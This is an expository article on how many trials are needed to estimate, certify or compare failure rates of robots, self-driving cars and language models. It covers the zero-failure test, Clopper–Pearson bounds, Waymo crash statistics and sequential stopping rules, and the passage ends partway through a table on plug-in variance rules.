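# How many trials it takes to compare policies or certify a rare failure rate

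## What is being decided when a policy is tried out?

Engineers usually learn how well an automated system does its job by running it many times under realistic conditions, scoring each run, and inferring from the scores how the system will behave once people depend on it. Makers of robots, self-driving cars and language models all work this way, using the same statistics as factory inspection and medical trials. A few dozen runs are enough to learn that a robot arm usually picks up a cup, but estimating the rate of an accident that happens once in a hundred thousand runs takes far more. Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from having to make decisions about such rare accidents with a practical number of trials.

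### The vocabulary of a trial

A *policy* is the rule or system being tested, which chooses actions, such as a robot controller, a driving system, or a language model working on a task. A *trial* is one run of the policy from start to scored outcome. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) describes how trials are run on a robot arm. The objects start in positions that vary at random from trial to trial, the policy acts for a set number of steps, a person or a trained classifier marks the result as success or failure, and then a person or another program resets the scene. Because the starting positions vary and many policies choose their actions partly at random, the same policy can succeed on one trial and fail on the next.

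The results depend on a fixed probability called the *failure rate*, p, which is the probability that one trial under real-use conditions ends in the failure of interest. A policy with p = 0.01 fails once in 100 trials on average, though any given set of 100 may well contain no failures, or three. The tester has to decide what counts as a failure before counting starts. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, that a 90% success rate with retries allowed is a different result from 90% at the first attempt.

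Pass or fail is a coarse way to score. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that completes nine tenths of its task and one that never moves, both of which have a success rate of zero. A finer score can reward partial progress and subtract points for damage. The *value* of a policy is its expected score per trial, catastrophes included, which is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability. The *range*, R, is the difference between the best and worst possible scores, whether or not any trial has produced either. The range is 1 if a success counts 1 and a failure 0, but it can be thousands of times larger if the score also accounts for wrecked equipment or injured people.

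### Estimating, certifying and comparing

People run trials to answer different questions, and the question largely determines how many trials they need.

*Estimating* a rate means putting a number on it, with a margin of error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) states the task formally. The tester samples real environments, gives the policy a score between 0 and 1 in each, and computes an interval that contains the true average with probability at least 1 − α. Here α is the *error probability*, the allowed chance that the procedure's claim is wrong, and 1 − α is the *confidence*. (Many papers write δ for α.) With α = 0.05, someone who keeps using the procedure makes a false claim at most one time in 20 in the long run. An interval from 0 to 1 always meets this requirement but is useless, so the tester also wants a narrow interval, which requires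 more trials.

After n independent trials of a policy with true failure rate p, the observed failure rate typically misses p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error. A 95% interval reaches roughly two standard errors to either side. For a success rate near 0.5, *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot policies, puts that at about 30 percentage points either way with 10 trials and about 10 points with 100, so ten times as many trials make the interval only about three times narrower.

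*Certifying* is one-sided: a *certificate* states only that p lies below a *target rate*, p0. The procedure that issues it must have a probability of at most α of wrongly passing a policy whose failure rate is p0. A regulator who demands fewer than one serious failure in 100,000 trials does not need to know whether the true rate is one in a million or one in ten million. The number of trials needed depends mainly on how small the target is. Searching for failures, however thoroughly, is a different task. Lee and Kochenderfer, of NASA's Ames Research Center and Stanford University, separate finding disturbances that make a system fail from estimating how probable a failure is. Finding one failure proves that p is above zero but does not show how large p is.

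*Comparing* two policies means deciding which has the higher value. The tester can do this without knowing either value precisely. The result doesn't show that the better policy is safe, since it may still fail far too often to be certified.

A tester comparing policies may announce an improvement that does not exist or miss a real one. The error probability α limits the false announcements. A tester could avoid them entirely by never announcing anything, so a second quantity is needed. *Power* is the probability that the procedure reaches the favourable verdict on a policy that really is better (or, for a certificate, good enough). Snyder and colleagues treat α as a hard limit. Among the procedures that meet it, they look for one that keeps both the expected number of trials and the chance of a missed improvement low, with a weight that sets how many extra trials a smaller chance of a miss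 is worth.

The number of trials needed to compare two policies depends heavily on the size of the difference between them. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of AI coding agents on a single task, estimates that it takes about 21 runs of each version to detect the gain from a better underlying model, and roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent to tell apart agents that use the same model. Robotics researchers often have fewer trials, and Snyder and colleagues put the usual number on hardware at 10 to 60. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) discusses an example from Kress-Gazit and colleagues in which each policy had 20 trials and the success rates were 18 percentage points apart, yet the chance that the lower-scoring policy was really better exceeded one in ten. It also quotes a warning from a team at the Toyota Research Institute that many robotics papers may be reporting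 noise because their tests have too little statistical power.

Researchers do not always distinguish these tasks, but a method that reduces the trials needed for one may not do so for another. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) explicitly aims to estimate the performance of one policy and does not claim to rank several. Its method chooses which camera angles, table heights and object positions to try next, within a budget of 100 real trials.

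### Absolute and relative error

Whether a margin of error is large or small depends on what it is compared with. The *absolute error* of an estimate is its distance from the true value, and the *relative error* is that distance divided by the true value. *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* (Wu and Kawai, 2025), a review of rules for ending a series of random samples, gives a requirement for each. For an estimated rate p̂ and a tolerance ε, the absolute version requires that |p̂ − p| exceed ε with probability at most α, and the relative version replaces ε with εp.

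The choice between absolute and relative error matters little when the success rate is 0.5, since an error of 0.01 is 2% of the true value. It matters much more when the failure rate is 0.0001. Estimates of 0 and 0.01 are then both within an absolute tolerance of 0.01, with errors of 0.0001 and 0.0099. Yet the first estimate implies that the policy never fails, and the second that it fails a hundred times as often as it really does.

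Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, therefore measure error against p itself. They observe that plain sampling of a very rare event will most likely return an estimate of exactly zero, and they count this as a substantial error. The relative error is then 100%. *Safe Start* (2026), on decisions under extreme risks, applies the same standard. The direction of the error also matters. An estimate that is too low hides a real failure mode, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes, while one that is too high raises false alarms and sends auditors to the wrong place.

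Estimating p to a given relative precision takes many trials when p is small. Dividing the standard error by p gives √((1 − p)/(np)), which for small p is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. When p is small, a standard error of 10% of p therefore requires about 100 observed failures. Reaching that 10% takes 100 trials at p = 0.5 and about a million at p = 0.0001. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes ten million trials.

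### Why trials are scarce

Almost no one who works with physical machines can run ten million trials. Zhou and colleagues report that the evaluation of OpenVLA, a model that controls robot arms from written instructions, took more than 2,500 trials on four robot set-ups at three institutions, and over 100 hours of human labour to reset scenes, run the policies and record results. Their own system automates most of that work and runs about 500 trials in 24 hours. At that pace, a failure with a rate of one in 100,000 would appear about once every 200 days. Gao and colleagues note that trials also require equipment and energy, and that a failed attempt may break something or leave the robot unable to continue.

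Software trials don't have to be reset by hand, but they do need computing. *EarlyEval* (2026) collects the costs of running language-model agents on sets of programming tasks. A single pass over SWE-bench Verified, one of the cheaper sets, costs several hundred dollars, and a pass over SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three models. A development team may want dozens of such passes. But costs vary a great deal. Ten attempts at the task in *Identical Runs, Different Results* cost roughly $8, not counting the cost of checking the results for rule-breaking.

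Harm limits how much a system can be tested in the real world, whatever the budget. Lee and Kochenderfer observe that real-world tests of safety-critical systems can be too dangerous during development. For example, testing on public roads until the rate of fatal crashes is known to within 10% would result in 100 fatal crashes.

### Small rates in large-scale use

It might seem reasonable to ignore a failure so rare that no affordable test will show it. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often people will use the policy. Over N uses, the expected number of failures is Np. The chance of at least one takes one more step. A single use goes well with probability 1 − p, so N independent uses all go well with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a failure rate of one in 100,000:

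| Uses (N) | Expected failures (Np) | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

When Np is well below 1, the chance of at least one failure nearly equals the expected number of failures. As Np grows, the chance approaches 1 while the expected number keeps rising. The formula for the chance assumes that failures are independent, but real failures often cluster, for example when one software fault affects a whole fleet on the same icy morning. Clustering doesn't change the expected number, but it concentrates failures into fewer days, with longer quiet periods between them.

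Language models are the extreme case. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares test sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models handle every day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a billion means one failure a day on average. Some queries are much more likely than others to cause a failure, so the paper gives each query its own failure probability p_i and writes the chance of at least one failure as 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), with the product taken over all queries. If every p_i equals p, this is the formula above.

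Differences between models that look negligible on a test also grow with use. As Kim and colleagues point out, a model with 99.9% accuracy fails 1,000 times per million queries, while one with 99.999% accuracy fails 10 times. Both would most likely answer every question correctly on a 100-question test. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies measured failure rates by query volume, and warns that models with comparable scores can differ tenfold or more in expected failures. Its forecasts also depend on what the tester counts as a failure. The ratios between the models' failure rates changed when the definition was widened to include gibberish.

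### A cautious policy and a fast one

In an invented example, two policies can do the same job. The cautious policy scores 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0, and it never causes a catastrophe. The fast policy scores 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, except that in one trial in 10,000 it causes a catastrophe, which scores −10,000. Scores run from −10,000 to 1, a range of 10,001.

The value of the cautious policy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. For the fast policy, ordinary trials contribute 0.9999 × 0.8, or just under 0.8, and the catastrophe contributes 0.0001 × (−10,000) = −1, for a total of about −0.2. The cautious policy is therefore better by about 0.7 per trial, even though the fast policy does the job more often. This ranking depends on the penalty assigned to a catastrophe, which is a judgement someone has to make before any trial begins. If the penalty were about 3,000 instead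 of 10,000, the two policies would have the same value.

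## How many failure-free trials certify a failure rate?

With a penalty of 10,000, the fast policy would be worth as much as the cautious one if it caused a catastrophe in about three trials out of 100,000 instead of ten. Someone willing to use it at that rate would want to certify a target rate, p0, of 0.00003. The most direct evidence would be a long run of trials without a catastrophe, and we can calculate the required length with a little algebra.

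### The zero-failure test

The tester fixes a number of trials, n, runs them, and passes the policy only if all n go well. If the trials are independent, a policy with failure rate p passes with probability (1 − p)^n. A certificate allows a policy at p0 to pass with probability at most α, so

(1 − p0)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms turns this into n × ln(1 − p0) ≤ ln(α). Since ln(1 − p0) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

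n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p0)

With p0 = 0.001 and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or about 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 trials. At 99% confidence, the tester needs 4,603. A policy that fails more often than p0 is even less likely to pass, so the same n is enough for any higher failure rate.

When p0 is small, ln(1 − p0) is about −p0. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the formula simplifies to n ≈ 3/p0, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Conversely, after n trials without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 99.9% it becomes 6.9.

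| Target rate (p0) | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence | Time for 95% at 500 trials a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 1.4 hours |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 14 hours |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6 days |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 60 days |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 20 months |

The last column uses the pace of the automated robot station that Zhou and colleagues built. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% makes the test about 50% longer, and lowering the target failure rate by a factor of ten makes it ten times as long. Certifying the fast policy at p0 = 0.00003 would take about 100,000 trials without a catastrophe, or 200 days at the same pace.

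Small tests certify very little. In the range usual on robot hardware, 10 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 26%, and 60 show that it is below 5%. (For so few trials the rule of three is slightly too pessimistic, and these figures come from the full formula.)

A 95% certificate comes from a test that rejects at least 95% of policies whose failure rate is exactly at the target. The probability that a certified policy is good enough is a different number, because it also depends on prior knowledge of how many good policies people submit. If a developer submits 20 versions of a policy that is exactly at the target, each for a fresh test, the chance of getting at least one certificate is up to 64%, so whoever issues the certificates needs to know about the failed attempts.

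### Allowing for a few failures

One failure ends the zero-failure test, even if it comes on the last trial of 2,995. The tester can instead decide beforehand to tolerate up to k failures, in exchange for a longer test. The chance that a policy at p0 has k or fewer failures in n trials is a sum of binomial probabilities, one for each count from 0 to k:

Σ C(n, i) × p0^i × (1 − p0)^(n − i), for i = 0 to k

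Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. The tester picks the smallest n for which this sum is at most α. When k = 0, the sum is just (1 − p0)^n, which gives the formula above. At 95% confidence and for small p0, allowing one failure takes about 4.74/p0 trials and allowing two takes about 6.30/p0. For p0 = 0.001, the exact numbers are 4,742 and 6,294.

The same sum gives an upper bound on p after any test. If k trials out of n failed, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have had probability α. This is the *Clopper–Pearson bound*, published in 1934. One failure in 2,995 trials, for instance, gives a bound of about 0.0016. The more familiar interval of two standard errors either side of the observed rate doesn't work when no trials fail. The observed rate and the standard error calculated from it are then both 0, so the interval would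 imply that the policy can never fail.

The tester must choose k before the trials begin. Suppose a tester plans a zero-failure test of 2,995 trials, sees one failure, and continues to 4,742 trials to try to pass with one. The probability that a policy at p0 passes then rises from 5% to about 7.6%, because it has two chances to pass. Testers who want to check results as they arrive need rules designed for that.

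### How often a good policy passes

A policy may also fail the tests above even though its true failure rate is below the target. With a target of 0.001, a policy with p = 0.0001 has a tenth of the permitted failure rate. Its probability of completing 2,995 trials without a failure is 0.9999^2,995, or 74%, so it fails the test about one time in four. To pass nine times in ten, a policy needs a failure rate about 1/28 of the target.

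Allowing failures raises the power, as these figures for p0 = 0.001 and 95% confidence show:

| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance of passing if p = 0.0005 | Chance of passing if p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | about 19,400 | 82% | over 99.9% |

If a policy's failure rate is far below the target, allowing one failure is well worth the 1,747 extra trials. But a policy with half the target failure rate needs more than six times as many trials as the zero-failure test requires before its chance of passing exceeds 80%. The formula 3/p0 therefore gives the minimum number of trials, and a realistic plan starts from a guess at the policy's true failure rate.

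The fast policy, whose catastrophe rate is also 0.0001, would pass the 2,995-trial test 74% of the time and be correctly certified as having a rate below one in 1,000. It would still be worth less than the cautious policy, because its rate is above the break-even rate of 0.00003. A developer who chooses the target rate to suit the testing budget can end up with a valid certificate that doesn't help them choose between the policies.

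### Why no stopping rule gets below the limit

A short proof shows that no rule can certify a policy in fewer trials than the zero-failure number, even one that checks the results after every trial and stops once the scores look steady enough.

Suppose a rule passes any policy whose first n trials are all failure-free. A policy whose failure rate is exactly p0 has probability (1 − p0)^n of producing such a run, so the rule's chance of wrongly passing it is at least (1 − p0)^n. To keep that chance at or below α, n must be at least ln(α)/ln(1 − p0), which is about ln(1/α)/p0 for small p0.

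Even a perfect policy needs about 3/p0 trials before the tester can rule out a failure rate of p0 at 95% confidence. With fewer trials, a policy that fails at rate p0 could plausibly have succeeded every time by luck. The spread of the scores doesn't help distinguish the two policies, because it is the same for both until one fails.

The calculation changes slightly if the rule includes some randomness. A rule that ignores the trials and passes every policy with probability 0.05 has an error probability of 5%, but its power is also only 5%. If a rule must instead pass a perfect policy within n trials at least 80% of the time, then by the same reasoning it passes a policy with failure rate p0 with probability at least 0.8 × (1 − p0)^n. Keeping this below 5% still takes about 2.8/p0 trials.

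The zero-failure test can end at the first failure, which saves trials when the policy is bad. With p0 = 0.001, the test takes about 100 trials on average for a policy with a failure rate of 1 in 100, and about 950 for one exactly at the target. A policy must complete all 2,995 trials to pass.

The proof assumes that every trial is a fair sample of real use and that the tester knows nothing else about the policy. To certify a policy with fewer trials, the tester has to give up one of these assumptions, for example by making the trials harder than real use or by relying on other evidence.

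### Flight software

Aviation has some of the strictest reliability targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test flight-control software against a required failure probability between 10^-7 and 10^-9 for a mission of one to ten hours.

Software fails at unpredictable moments because the inputs that expose its faults arrive unpredictably, even though it does not wear out and a given program in a given state always responds to an input in the same way. Butler and Finelli therefore treat each input as a trial with a fixed failure probability. A flight control program may handle ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. To fail in fewer than one such flight in a billion, it must fail on fewer than about three inputs in 10^15.

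A program that just meets this standard runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1,141,550 years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 units side by side would cut the average wait for one failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten units.

These durations are average waits for a first failure, and a single failure is poor evidence of the failure rate. The paper's appendix describes a test to distinguish a system that fails once in 10 billion hours from one that fails once in a billion. The tester waits for a chosen number of failures and rejects the system if they come too quickly. If the test stops at the first failure and rejects only 5% of good systems, it accepts more than half of the bad ones. If it waits for three failures, it accepts only one or two in 100 bad systems, but the average test on 10,000 units then lasts 342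 years.

The zero-failure formula gives a somewhat shorter test that is no more practical. Showing at 95% confidence that software fails less than once in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours of running without a failure, or 34 years on 10,000 units. Software with a tenth of that failure rate would again pass only 74% of the time. Even at the loosest end of the requirement, one failure in 10 million hours, the test would take over 300 years on ten units.

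Butler and Finelli also examine two ways of claiming high reliability from less testing. The first uses a *reliability growth model*. Engineers usually correct a program each time it fails, and the model extrapolates the falling failure rate to future versions. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, removing six bugs from one program cut its failure probability from 0.98 per input to 0.0008. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and calculated that the program would reach the flight standard after 23 bugs were removed. But each bug is harder to find than the last, and at ten inputs a second the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

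The other approach uses redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system acts on the majority answer, so it fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails with probability p and the failures are independent, the system fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 3p² for small p. Versions that each fail once in a million runs would then make a system that fails about three times in 10^12 runs. A tester could establish the one-in-a-million rate for each version with a practical number of runs, then calculate the system's failure rate from it.

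The weak point is the assumption that the versions fail independently, which the tester would have to demonstrate. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Two independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would have only about an 8% chance of revealing it. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would produce. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove independence but can never confirm it at the failure rates that matter in flight.

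### How many miles a self-driving car would need

Car makers face a less extreme target, and they can test on the road. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) treat each mile as a trial and use human drivers as the standard. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven. By the time of the report, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years.

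The report gives the number of miles for each of three tasks:

| Task | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify a rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show an improvement of 20% on human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

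All the figures are for 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock convert the mileages into years by assuming a fleet of 100 cars that drive day and night at 25 miles an hour. For deaths, this fleet would need about 12.5 years to certify the rate, 400 to estimate it and 500 to show the improvement.

The 275 million miles come from the zero-failure formula. For the estimate, a 95% interval reaches 20% either side of the estimated rate once there are (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles. For the improvement, Kalra and Paddock use

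n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ0 − λ))²

where λ0 is the human rate and λ is the rate of the new cars. The 1.645 keeps false claims to 5% and the 0.842 brings the power to 80%. Without the 0.842 the result is 5 billion miles, a test that a car 20% safer than human drivers would pass only half of the time. The gap between the two rates appears squared in the denominator, so small improvements are very expensive to prove. An improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles.

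Showing that a car's failure rate is lower than the known human rate is also certification, with the human rate as p0. It takes about 40 times as many miles as the zero-failure test because Kalra and Paddock require that a car only 20% safer than human drivers pass 80% of the time. The same car would complete the zero-failure test's 275 million miles without a death only 9% of the time.

They consider even these numbers optimistic, because the formulas treat the human rate as fixed and known. Drivers do not report every crash, and the American death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. A test that allowed for uncertainty in the human rate would take even longer.

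### Evidence from driverless fleets

Fleets have since become much larger than the 100 cars that Kalra and Paddock imagined. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, operates nearly 4,000 vehicles, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

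Waymo's total exceeds every figure in the table for injuries and crashes but is just below the smallest figure for deaths. Its published results and an independent study of its earlier driving allow a closer check. The table below gives rates per million miles, with one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limits. The crash counts for Waymo's own data are calculated from its published rates and totals.

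| Outcome | Miles | Driverless crashes | Driverless rate | Upper limit | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash that a person would report to the police | about 50 million | 64 | 1.28 | 1.6 | 4.06 |
| Any injury | 271.3 million | about 183 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 271.3 million | about 80 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 271.3 million | about 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

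For all four outcomes, the upper limit is well below the human rate. The mileage is therefore enough to certify that the fleet as a whole crashes less often than human drivers in the same areas, if the human rates are accurate. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes more data. It requires 96 events, and only injury crashes exceed that number. Airbag crashes come close, but there were only three serious crashes, which is far too few.

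The police-reportable crashes come from *Rise of the machines* (2026), an independent study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. It covers July 2021 to December 2024, and they submitted it to a journal in July 2026. Operators must report even contacts too slight for an ordinary driver to report, so a direct comparison of federal reports with human crash rates would make the robotaxis look far worse than they are. The researchers read the accounts of 977 incidents, discarded about a quarter, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each of the rest. The answer was yes or maybe for 22%. Carrier Management (2026) gives the resulting count of 64 driverless Waymo crashes, and Smart Cities Dive gives the human rate of 4.06. The 68% reduction is an average over cities that differ widely. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash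 rates* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the robotaxis crashed slightly more often than human drivers, but they drove too few miles there for the difference to be conclusive.

Injuries have the longest published record. In 2024, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published a comparison covering 7.14 million miles. It found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles against a human rate of 2.80, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 20. Three crashes were enough to certify that Waymo's rate was below the human one, but they narrowed it only to between 0.09 and 1.2. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is within that interval. The peer-reviewed successor, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), raised the total to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. Waymo's current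 figures use the same methods.

Serious injuries show how little a clean record can mean over a short distance. In June 2026 Waymo pointed out that its cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a crash that caused serious injury or death, where a typical human driver would have had about 1.2. With 1.2 expected, the chance of having none is e^-1.2, or 30%, so an ordinary driver could easily have had the same record. The rule of three requires the expected number to reach 3. Waymo's latest figures include no such crash in three of its five areas:

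| Area | Miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.004% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |

At 95% confidence, Los Angeles passes the zero-failure test by a wide margin, Austin passes narrowly, and Atlanta fails. Waymo uses two-sided intervals, which allow only a 2.5% chance of error in each direction and raise the requirement from 3 expected crashes to 3.7, so Austin would narrowly fail.

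Each of these results depends on the human rate used as p0, which is easy to get wrong. Waymo notes that American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet operator counts its own crashed vehicles, so 3.3 is the fair comparison. If 1.9 were the benchmark, an average fleet would appear to crash almost twice as often as human drivers.

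Other differences favour the robotaxis. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the independent researchers acknowledged that Waymo did not drive on freeways during their study and that its cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. The researchers removed freeway crashes and freeway miles from the human data, so their result applies only to other roads. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate even in empty cars, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. Infobae also reports the objection that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. Passing a test against that average does not show that a robotaxi is safer than an attentive person in a new car.

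Waymo also pools the miles from all its software versions, although a certificate strictly applies to one fixed policy. It explains that splitting the record would reduce statistical power. The record has only three serious-injury crashes, so splitting it would leave almost no data on them to compare.

Waymo has not yet driven far enough to certify a death rate below the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo's total is slightly short of that. Human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's total distance. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Teoh and his colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports up to the end of 2024, but at the human rate only about half a death would be expected in about 50 million driverless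 miles.

How long it takes to drive enough miles depends on how safe the cars are. Allowing one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and allowing two would raise it to about 578 million. If the cars' death rate were 80% below that of human drivers, similar to the reduction in injury crashes, they would pass the test that allows two deaths 87% of the time. Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week in June 2026 and would reach 578 million around the end of 2027. If the cars were only 20% safer, they would need the 11 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, or more than 50 years of driving at that pace.

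## How does a stopping rule use the sample variance?

The zero-failure test and similar tests fix the number of trials in advance, but most testers watch the results arrive and would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. A *stopping rule* uses the results so far to determine, after each trial or batch, whether to run another. Testing can stop sooner when the scores vary less. If a policy scores between 0.48 and 0.52 on every trial, testers can estimate its average accurately from far fewer trials than if its scores jump between 0 and 1. Many stopping rules therefore track the *sample variance*, which measures how spread out the scores have been so far.

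### The cost of checking after every trial

Suppose a developer computes an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every trial and stops as soon as it excludes the old policy's success rate. If the new policy has exactly the same rate, one planned check gives a false alarm 5% of the time. But the developer stops at the first alarm, so every extra check is another chance to be wrong. For normally distributed scores with a known variance and equally spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm grows as follows:

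| Number of checks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Each additional check raises the chance of a false alarm, though by less than five percentage points, because successive checks share most of their data. A developer who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to see a false alarm eventually, so a valid stopping rule has to make each check stricter than a single planned check would be.

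### Wald's test for pass/fail trials

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald found an efficient way to do this when each trial either passes or fails. For his *sequential probability ratio test*, the tester names the target rate p0 and a lower rate p1, which a policy worth certifying would have. After each trial, the tester calculates how many times more probable the results would be at p1 than at p0. With k failures in n trials, this *likelihood ratio* is

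(p1/p0)^k × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^(n − k)

The tester certifies the policy once the ratio reaches power/α, rejects it once the ratio falls to (1 − power)/(1 − α), and otherwise runs another trial.

With p0 = 0.001, p1 = 0.0001, α = 0.05 and a power of 90%, the limits are 0.9/0.05 = 18 and 0.1/0.95 = 0.105. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and each failure divides it by ten. With no failures, the ratio reaches 18 after ln(18)/0.0009005, or about 3,210 trials. Each failure adds ln(10)/0.0009005, or about 2,560 trials. The test rejects a policy that fails once in the first 57 trials, twice in about the first 2,600 or three times in about the first 5,170.

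| True failure rate | Chance of a certificate | Average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | practically 0 | 160 |
| 0.001 | 5.3% | 2,100 |
| 0.0001 | 96% | 3,900 |
| 0 | 100% | 3,210 |

A fixed test that allows two failures has about the same power as Wald's test and takes 6,294 trials if it runs to the end. Wald's test saves trials mostly by rejecting bad policies early. It can save far fewer on good policies, because no rule can certify a policy much before trial 2,995.

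The chances of a certificate differ from the planned 5% and 90% because Wald's limits are approximate. They would be exact if the ratio always landed on a limit, but one failure divides the ratio by ten and usually takes it well below the lower limit. The error probability is slightly too high. A tester who needs a strict guarantee can raise the upper limit from 18 to 1/α = 20, which moves the earliest possible certificate to trial 3,327.

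Wald's test uses the probability of each result under both hypotheses. For pass/fail trials, the two hypothesized failure rates give these probabilities, and the sample variance adds nothing because it follows from the observed failure rate. With finer scores, the tester rarely knows the probability of every possible score, so the sample variance becomes useful.

### Treating the sample variance as the true one

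A tester who knew the true variance σ² could calculate the number of trials in advance. The average of t scores has a standard error of σ/√t, so a 95% interval extends ε on either side of the average when t = (1.96σ/ε)². For ε = 0.01, that is about 384 trials if the standard deviation σ is 0.1 and 9,604 if it is 0.5.

A *plug-in variance rule* puts the sample variance into such a formula and relies on the normal approximation. In Stein's two-stage method, an early version, the tester runs a first batch of m trials, uses its sample variance to calculate how many trials the desired interval needs, and runs the rest. Stein replaced 1.96 with a slightly larger number from Student's t-distribution to account for the uncertainty in the variance. Mnih (2008), in *Efficient Stopping Rules*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, notes that this method gives the intended confidence when the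 scores are normally distributed, but needs roughly twice as many trials as a rule that uses the true variance.

Mnih also tested a plug-in rule by Holmes, Gray and Isbell that aims for a relative error of at most ε. It works as follows:

1. Run a minimum number of trials, such as 30.
2. Calculate the average score and the sample variance V.
3. Calculate the number of trials required, z² × ((1 + ε)/ε)² × V/average², where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 1.645 for 90%.
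4. Stop if that many trials have already taken place. Otherwise run up to that number and return to step 2.

The formula comes from requiring the half-width of the interval to be at most ε times the lowest plausible average. Mnih set ε and α to 0.1, so the rule should have missed the true average by more than 10% in at most one run in ten. He tried it on scores with a true average of 0.1, drawn from a normal distribution and from a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values more often.

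| Minimum number of trials | Wrong answers, normal scores | Wrong answers, Laplace scores |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | 36% |
| 100 | 16% | 22% |
| 500 | 10% | 13% |

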